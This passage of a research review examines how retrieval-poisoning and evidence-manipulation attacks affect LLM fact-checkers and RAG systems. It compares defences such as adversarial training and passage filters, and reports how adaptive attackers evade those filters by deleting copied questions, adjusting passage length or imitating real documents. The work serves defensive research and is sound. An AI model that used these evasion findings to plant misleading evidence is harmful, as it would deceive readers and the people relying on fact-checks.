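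| Model | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | WebQuestions | Natural Questions, Llama 3 70B | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, before training | 33.2 | 56.5 | 38.3 | 36.9 | 38.6 |
| After ordinary fine-tuning | 49.7 | 66.6 | 46.8 | 43.3 | 42.5 |
| After adversarial round 1 | 53.1 | 66.7 | 47.6 | 47.2 | 51.4 |
| After round 2 | 57.7 | 69.3 | 48.9 | 48.2 | 46.1 |
| After round 3 | 56.1 | 67.9 | 48.5 | 49.2 | 48.9 |
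| RetRobust 13B | 50.5 | 66.7 | 49.5 | 52.3 | 48.3 |

On Natural Questions, ordinary fine-tuning raised the score by 16.5 points, and two adversarial rounds added another 8. On TriviaQA and WebQuestions, the adversarial rounds added less than 3 points. Much of the improvement came from ordinary fine-tuning, which teaches the model to answer questions from documents and doesn't need an attacker.

The method relies on the list still containing a document with the right answer. If an attacker has removed or crowded out every such document, the model can draw only on its parametric knowledge. Zhu and colleagues also tested question answering rather than classification, so the size of the gains may not carry over to rumour detectors or fact-checkers.

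*RbFT* (2025) describes another way to make misleading training documents. An LLM picks a plausible wrong answer of the same kind as the right one, such as another person or date, and rewrites a genuine passage to support it. This closely resembles fact tampering because only the decisive detail is false. The model therefore needs another document or its own memory to detect the error.

### Training a model to notice missing evidence

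Models need a different kind of training to handle deleted evidence, because a deletion can change the correct label. Suppose a fact-checker receives the claim "The company recalled its water in May" and the sentence "In May, the company recalled its water after a contamination test", which supports it. If an attacker deletes "In May", the fact-checker should answer "not enough information", but if the attacker deletes only "after a contamination test", the claim is still supported.

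Atanasova and colleagues used omissions like these in 2022 to train fact-checking models. Their contrastive method teaches a model to distinguish evidence that has lost a decisive detail from evidence that is still sufficient. In the best case, it raised the models' F1 score for judging whether evidence was sufficient by more than 15 points. Liu and colleagues, who list such omissions among the attacks on fact-checkers, note that missing adverbial phrases were the hardest for models to detect. These phrases describe how, when or where something happened, and the sentence usually reads well without them.

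Training for missing evidence conflicts with the usual adversarial training. If an attacker deletes every doubting comment under the water post, adversarial training keeps the label "false" and trains the classifier to predict it from whatever is left. Training for missing evidence would teach it to answer "not enough information". That answer reflects the evidence more accurately, but many detectors can answer only "true" or "false". A developer would have to add a third label and decide what the platform should do with posts that get it.

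### When should a model follow the evidence?

Robust training teaches a model to discount some evidence, but facts change, and a fact-checker must be able to accept new information that contradicts what it learned in training. VitaminC, a dataset that Tal Schuster and colleagues published in 2021, trains models to do this using pairs of nearly identical passages created from Wikipedia edits, only one of which supports a given claim.

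Suppose the claim is that a company has recalled more than 10,000 bottles. An early version of a web page gives the number as 8,000, which refutes the claim, and an updated version gives it as 12,000, which supports the claim. A verifier trained on both versions learns to rely on the number in the page instead of its memory. But if an attacker changes 8,000 to 12,000, the same training leads the verifier to accept the false number.

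The conflict is clearest when a real update and a forgery have exactly the same text. In both of the following cases, the model remembers from training that the brand has never had a recall, and the evidence is a notice announcing one:

| | Real update | Forgery |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | The regulator recalled the water yesterday | There was no recall |
| Evidence shown to the model | A recall notice naming the brand | The same notice, written by an attacker |
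| Correct label for "The water has been recalled" | True | False |
| What the model should do | Follow the evidence | Resist the evidence |

A model that receives only the claim and the notice must treat the two cases alike, so it will be wrong in one of them. Training determines which case it gets wrong but can't make it right in both, because nothing in the text distinguishes them.

The mix of real and forged examples in training matters a great deal. Suppose a developer trains a model on 100 notices that contradict its memory, of which 80 are forgeries and 20 are real updates. If the model can't tell them apart, rejecting all of them gives it 80% accuracy. If 95% of such notices are real after deployment, the same policy is right only 5% of the time. Accepting every notice would be right 95% of the time, but an attacker who learned this could send more forgeries.

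Researchers have used similar data to teach opposite behaviour. *RbFT* replaces the answer in a passage with a wrong one and trains the model to resist it. *Faithfulness-QA* (2026) also alters passages, by replacing names, but aims to make models more faithful to the text they receive. It cites a 2024 finding by Wu and colleagues that even leading models often ignored retrieved text that conflicted with what they remembered. Models can trust either evidence or memory too much, and training against one problem can make the other worse.

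### Can training teach a model to tell updates from forgeries?

Some newer methods try to teach models both to use reliable documents and to resist misleading ones. *Parameters vs. Context* (2026) also aims to make the model fall back on its memory when the documents are poor. It has several LLM agents debate each question, then collects their right answers, their wrong answers and the points where they changed their answers. Training then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. This made models more robust to misleading documents in several kinds of conflict.

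Such training works because the developer knows the correct answer to every training question. After deployment, nobody supplies the answer, so the model has to rely on features that were associated with reliable evidence in the training data, and a fluent forgery may have all of those features.

Conflicts between documents and memory also have different causes, and one rule may not suit them all. *Regime-Aware Peer Specialization for Robust RAG under Heterogeneous Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) criticises existing methods for generally treating all conflicts alike. *ConflictRAG* (2026) separates factual, temporal and opinion conflicts between documents before trying to resolve them. In its example, an older and a newer guideline recommend different amounts of vitamin D. Neither is a forgery, and a model that knows the dates can prefer the newer one.

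Attackers can exploit a preference for newer information. *PURPOSE* (2026) describes an attack on systems designed to resolve conflicts, in which the attacker plants a document that presents a false claim as a recent change in the facts. The document therefore doesn't have to contradict the model's existing knowledge. This attack was consistently more effective against such systems than earlier ones, even though the attacker had no access to the systems' internals.

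To separate updates from forgeries, a model needs information that an attacker can't easily copy, such as the address from which the program fetched the notice or the regulator's own list of recalls. Developers can include this information in the training examples, much as Pan and colleagues trained models to use credibility labels. The inputs would then show that the forged notice from the example came from an unknown website and the real one from the regulator, so they would no longer be identical. The model could still fail if an attacker got a forgery onto the regulator's site.

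Developers can measure excessive distrust by pairing each forged document in a test with a real update that makes the same kind of change. The main tests of CogniDir and ATM contain no such pairs, so a model that rejects many true corrections could still score well on them.

### Unfamiliar attacks

ATM's gains partly carried over to false documents written by LLMs other than the attacker it was trained against. On Natural Questions, two adversarial rounds added 8.0 points when Mixtral-8×7B wrote the false documents and 4.9 when Llama 3 70B did. RetRobust did better than ATM against Llama 3 70B's documents, although it was trained on irrelevant documents, not fabricated ones. On PopQA, which ATM was not trained on, ATM did best after one round and lost five points in the second, while its scores on the three datasets it was trained on rose. Some of what it learned in the second round was probably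 specific to those three datasets.

All of these false documents were still misleading passages that an LLM wrote about the question, so the tests don't show how the model would handle a different kind of manipulation, such as embedded instructions or a false update. Tong and colleagues similarly acknowledge that they didn't thoroughly test comments from unfamiliar LLMs or prompts, and that LLM-written comments can't fully represent what real attackers post.

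*RADAR* (2026), a fake-news detector that shares its name with the machine-text detector, offers some evidence from a related problem. It trains in rounds against an LLM that changes facts in real news articles, and both can consult retrieved news. The detector generally improved from round to round and also improved on fake news from an attacker it had not trained against. That attacker changed the article being judged, not the evidence, so the result is encouraging but doesn't show whether resistance to poisoned evidence would transfer to new attackers as well.

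### The cost of retraining

Attackers can change their methods at any time, so developers may need to repeat the training after deployment. Retraining a small detector takes fairly little compute. CogniDir trains a BERT-based model, and its largest training set has 1,689 articles and about 20,000 comments. *RADAR* also uses a small detector so that it can be updated in every round.

Retraining an LLM takes much more work. In each round of ATM, the attacker writes new documents, the answering model scores them, and both models are trained. Zhu and colleagues list the long training time as a limitation. A developer who uses an LLM through another company's online service may not be able to train it this way.

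Each update also needs new tests on clean evidence and true corrections, since the training could have made the model worse at handling either. These tests need fresh examples with reliable labels, which are scarce just after a new attack or a breaking news event. If the developer switches to a better LLM, the training has to start again, because the resistance is stored in the old model's weights.

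## Why has no defence fully neutralised evidence manipulation?

Some manipulations leave no trace in the material that a classifier reads, so better training or filtering can't reveal them. Others leave traces, but researchers have tested few defences against attackers who try to hide those traces. Many known attacks on fact-checkers have no published defence. Combining defences helps less if they miss the same items.

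### Two worlds that look the same

Robust training can't teach a model to tell a real recall notice from an identical forgery, and the same limit applies to any filter or vote that uses only the post and its evidence. Call the two cases the honest world and the forged world. If a classifier answers "true" with probability $q$ in both, its error rates are

$$e_{\text{honest}} = 1 - q, \qquad e_{\text{forged}} = q, \qquad e_{\text{honest}} + e_{\text{forged}} = 1.$$

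A classifier that always trusts the notice is wrong every time in the forged world, and one that flips a coin is wrong half the time in each world. A classifier that answers "unconfirmed" avoids both errors but gives no verdict in either world.

Real forgeries rarely match honest evidence exactly. If TV is the total variation distance between what the classifier reads in the two worlds, then

$$e_{\text{honest}} + e_{\text{forged}} \ge 1 - \mathrm{TV}.$$

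With a total variation distance of 0.9, the two error rates must add up to at least 10%, for example 5% each. This minimum rises as attackers get better at imitating honest evidence, but the argument doesn't imply that every forgery succeeds.

Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, came close to testing this prediction when they trained a filter to recognise poisoned documents among search results. On medical questions, it perfectly separated honest passages from poisoned ones built from a standard template (AUC 1.00). When they removed two features that gave the poisoned passages away but kept the false answer, the AUC fell to 0.50, the same as guessing. On general-knowledge questions, poisoned passages that closely imitated real ones reduced the AUC to 0.52. A different filter might still detect some difference, and one that used decision trees reached 0.57 on the altered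 medical passages. Each condition had only 40 test questions.

To do better, a classifier needs information that differs between the two worlds and that the attacker can't copy. Provenance is one example, such as the address from which the program fetched the notice. In Kumar and Sahaym's tests, the source's identity alone perfectly separated poisoned from honest documents, but only because they had assigned the identities themselves, so they don't count this as a detection result. Provenance also can't expose fluent falsehoods from legitimate sources, which they exclude.

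Independent sources help because the attacker has to forge or suppress each one. If an attacker had a 30% chance of controlling each source, independently of the others, the chance of controlling three would be 2.7%. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) found that attacks succeeded much less often when the collection held more genuine evidence on each question. However, the extra sources may need checking too.

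Prior knowledge can also help a classifier tell a true claim from a false one backed by manipulated evidence, although it helps least with recent events. Checking again later can help because new evidence usually makes the two cases easier to distinguish. If a post reports a product recall, for example, by the next day the regulator may have listed the brand, or the company may have denied the recall. The classifier can then replace its first verdict, though people who saw only that verdict may never learn of the change.

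### Deleted evidence can't be read back

An attacker can make two different situations look identical by deleting evidence, without forging any. Suppose an attacker removes all seven doubting comments under the false water rumour and leaves the two endorsements. Another post might have attracted only the same two endorsements, both honest. The classifier sees the same comments in both cases, so any data-side defence must return the same result for both.

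When an attacker deletes comments, a filter may have nothing to remove, because the remaining comments need not be poisoned. Voting can tolerate a few deletions if enough genuine comments remain. Contrastive training can help a model detect that a detail is missing, but not recover it.

Recovering deleted evidence requires a record from outside the remaining evidence. If only two endorsements remain but a counter still shows nine comments, the classifier could infer that seven comments are missing, but not what they said. They could have been all endorsements, all doubts, or any mix of the two. An archived copy would settle it if someone saved it before the attack. A platform can keep such copies of its own comments fairly easily, but an outside fact-checker would have to save web pages before knowing which ones mattered.

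Researchers could test how much these records help by giving a classifier the surviving comments alone, then adding the original count, and then the archived comments. The surviving comments would stay the same, so any improvement from the first condition to the last would come from the records.

Crowding honest documents out of the search results has a similar effect, but a defender can repair it. Kumar and Sahaym ran TrustRAG's published code on the top five search results for 100 questions. For 86 of the questions, all five passages were planted, and for 84, TrustRAG removed everything. The filter was largely right about those passages, but it left the LLM with no evidence. A deeper search could still find honest documents lower in the ranking, unless they no longer exist anywhere.

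### Most tests use attacks that don't adapt

Researchers usually test a defence on poisoned passages written without that defence in mind. Kumar and Sahaym examined 21 published evaluations of defences for retrieved documents. In at least eight, the poisoned passages contained the target question word for word. In five others, the passages had an unusual length or repeated the same text. A filter can score well in such a test by relying on these features, even if it would miss poisoned passages without them. Twelve of the 21 evaluations gave no false-alarm rate for the threshold that the defence used.

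Kumar and Sahaym tested how much one such feature mattered by deleting only the copied question from the original PoisonedRAG passages. The search still found 93% of the edited passages. The table shows the effect on five filters, including RAGDefender, which *Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (2025) introduced. "Missed" is the share of poisoned passages that got through, and "honest removed" is the share of honest passages that the filter discarded.

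| Filter | Missed, question included (%) | Honest removed (%) | Missed, question deleted (%) | Honest removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGuard, which checks wording and closeness to the question | 19.1 | 6.5 | 76.3 | 6.1 |
| TrustRAG, similarity stage only | 0.0 | 14.9 | 7.0 | 15.3 |
| RAGDefender, which groups similar passages | 4.5 | 2.5 | 17.2 | 11.7 |
| Duplicate filter | 67.8 | 0.5 | 98.9 | 0.9 |
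| Kumar and Sahaym's trained filter | 1.5 | 1.0 | 11.8 | 1.4 |

RAGuard depended heavily on the copied question, while TrustRAG hardly did, because the planted passages still resembled one another without it. But when Kumar and Sahaym adjusted the length of poisoned medical passages, the share TrustRAG missed rose from zero to 82.7%. Testing only one of these changes would have given a misleading picture of either filter.

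The same change in length caused their own filter to miss 98.6% of the poisoned passages, although its AUC was still 0.95. The filter still ranked most poisoned passages above honest ones, but nearly all the scores had dropped below the removal threshold. A new threshold that removed 5% of honest passages would have reduced the miss rate to 32.1%, but a defender would need to notice the change before choosing it.

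Kumar and Sahaym also simulated an attacker who could see whether each document got past their filter and then revise it. This attacker got 97.7% of the documents through. Filters the attacker had not targeted missed between 7% and 100% of the same documents, and the 7% came from a filter that blocked almost everything. Kumar and Sahaym had re-implemented most of the filters in these tests themselves. When they ran the published code of TrustRAG and RAGDefender on ten passages per question, deleting the copied question made less difference. The share of the poison removed fell from 99.6% to 98.0% for TrustRAG and from 88.4% to 83.0% for RAGDefender.

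An attacker may be able to evade a defence without knowing anything about it. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, tested detectors that look for unusual patterns in the search engine's scores, with thresholds intended to give a 1% false-alarm rate. With one planted passage among five results, two of the detectors caught 59 of the 60 cases in which the attacker's answer appeared in the output. With five planted passages, they caught none of 96 such cases, probably because one planted passage stands out from four genuine ones, while five planted passages resemble one another.

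They also found that the usual measure, attack success rate, can hide new errors. On one set of 100 questions, TrustRAG removed the attacker's answer from 20 outputs and introduced it into 20 others, so the rate didn't change. A manual review found 16 real improvements and only 6 real failures. In the other 14 apparent failures, the LLM had mentioned the false answer to question or reject it.

Telling the LLM to be cautious about unreliable evidence raised the share of answers that endorsed the attacker's claim from 35% to 61% on the same questions, according to an LLM judge. Dahal and Xiong used adapted versions of the defences, so the exact figures may not hold for the originals.

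Adaptive attackers don't always win. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) tested three of them on a system that answers questions about building rules. None did better than an ordinary attack on the same 72 items. One attacker could not produce any poisoned text for 40 of the items, and another seemed to weaken its own false claim by placing it next to genuine supporting text. This is limited evidence for the defence, because only one of the three attackers faced the layer it was designed to evade.

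Defences and attacks also keep changing in response to each other. *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* found that reordering search results by relevance greatly weakened earlier attacks and then proposed a stronger attack to test systems that reorder results this way.

### How many known attacks have a defence?

In their 2025 survey of automated fact-checking, Liu and colleagues found at least one published defence for 13 of the 53 attacks they covered.

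| What the attack changes | Attacks | With a published defence |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | 38 | 10 |
| Evidence | 13 | 2 |
| Claim and evidence together | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 53 | 13 |

Only two evidence attacks have a defence. The first adds web pages that are relevant to the claim but neither support nor contradict it. The defence, Quin+, combines searches by meaning and by keyword so that useful pages rank higher. The second attack removes details from genuine evidence, and contrastive training addresses it. Neither attack involves planting a false statement, the method that did the most damage in many of the experiments on fact-checkers.

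The count is a poor measure of how well any defence works. An attack counted as covered even if the defence reduced its effect only slightly, and a defence designed for one attack may help against others that nobody tested. The total also makes protection against poisoned evidence look more complete than it is, because ten of the 13 covered attacks act on the claim.

Liu and colleagues deliberately excluded fake-news detection, and with it many of the classifiers that read comments. Their table of defences also contains no general RAG defences, although some, such as RobustRAG and TrustRAG, already existed. A count of every method that might protect a classifier would therefore have been higher, even in 2025.

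More defences have appeared since the survey, including RAGDefender (later in 2025), SecureCollaRAG, and the warnings about deceptive intent from Wan and colleagues. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) looks for poisoning by measuring how strongly individual tokens affect the answer. *GuardRAG* (2026) filters retrieved documents without training a model or making extra LLM calls.

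Adding these to the count of two would be misleading, because most of the new methods protect systems that answer questions. A fact-checker often has to distinguish "refuted" from "not enough information", and a comment-based detector may not use search at all. A defender would need to repeat the tests on those tasks before concluding that a defence works against an attack. In 2026, Wei and colleagues still called research on LLMs as vulnerable parts of misinformation detection comparatively limited, though growing.

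### Do combined defences miss the same items?

If no single defence is good enough, a defender can use several and remove any item that at least one flags. Suppose two filters each miss 20% of poisoned items. If their misses are independent, 4% of the poisoned items get past both ($0.2 \times 0.2$). If they miss exactly the same items, 20% still get through.

Most cases fall somewhere in between. For filters with miss rates $m_1$ and $m_2$ whose misses have correlation $r$, the share that gets past both is

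$$m_{12} = m_1 m_2 + r\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}.$$

For the two 20% filters this comes to $0.04 + 0.16r$, so a correlation of 0.5 gives 12%, three times the figure for independent filters. False alarms also add up. If each filter wrongly removes 10% of honest items and these errors are independent, the pair removes 19%.

Defences that rely on similar signs are likely to miss the same items. A recall notice with an altered brand name, for example, would probably get past both a similarity filter and a detector of machine-written text. Checking the brand against the regulator's list would be a more useful second defence because it uses different information.

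Kumar and Sahaym's results show how much it can matter whether two defences miss the same passages. On medical passages of adjusted length, a filter based on the predictability of the wording missed 36.1%, and RAGuard missed 51.9%. Together they would miss 19% if their failures were independent, but 36.1% if RAGuard missed everything the other filter missed. Considerable overlap is likely because RAGuard partly uses the same signal.

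A better way to judge a second defence is to test it on attacks that beat the first. In *TRIS*, for example, adding an LLM check to two filters stopped about half of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. That is a substantial gain, but the three layers together were still far from near-perfect protection.

Zhang and colleagues compared seven defences against 13 attacks and found that defences combining several techniques worked best, but only partly reduced the damage. Detection alone had a negligible effect.

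In Wang and colleagues' tests of GPT-5.4 with three poisoned documents, STEEL did best against embedded instructions and a single direct request did best against tampering. These averages can't show whether the two procedures would work well together. Combining them might help if they were right about different claims, but the program would still need a way to choose between their answers when they disagreed, without information about which attack was used.

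### Is full neutralisation the right goal?

A defence can be worthwhile without stopping every attack. Email filters let some spam through, but they make sending it less profitable, and most people find email usable. By this standard, a defence against poisoned evidence succeeds if causing a wrong verdict takes more money or effort than the verdict is worth to the attacker.

If each attempt costs $c$ and succeeds with probability $p$, the attacker pays an average of $c/p$ for each wrong verdict. Suppose every attempt needs a new account that costs \$2. If 40% of attempts succeed, a wrong verdict costs \$5 on average. A filter that cuts the success rate to 4% raises that to \$50, which would deter a seller who hopes to gain \$20 from the water rumour. Raising the price of an account to \$20 would have the same effect without a filter, but honest newcomers would pay the higher price too.

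On this view, the two-world argument matters less. Perfect forgeries would still fool the classifier, but a defender may be able to make them too hard for most attackers to produce. Forcing attackers to have an LLM rewrite the text adds little difficulty, whereas requiring them to get the text onto a trusted site adds much more.

Some experiments support the argument that evading a defence can weaken an attack. When Kumar and Sahaym removed the two features that gave away poisoned medical passages, their filter missed every passage that reached it, though the search found only 18% of the altered passages. But when the passages also imitated the style of real documents, they got past the filter just as easily, and the search found 96% of them.

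The comparison with spam has limits. A spammer usually needs to reach many people and earns little from each message, so blocking 96% of the messages can ruin the business. Someone trying to influence an election or a share price may need only one wrong verdict and be willing to pay thousands of dollars for it, so the \$50 barrier would hardly deter them.

Email users also see the spam that gets through and can report it, which helps improve the filter. But a reader who sees a wrong verdict on an unfamiliar claim may have no reason to doubt or report it. The defender then can't measure $p$ accurately, and may believe that attacks have become expensive when they have only become harder to notice.

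Wei and colleagues argue that researchers should evaluate the risk from attackers with a given budget, instead of reporting accuracy under fixed conditions. A test could give every attacker \$100, a limited number of accounts and a week to adapt, and then count the wrong verdicts. The test would also need to limit how much honest evidence the defence could remove, since a filter could otherwise block all planted evidence by deleting everything.
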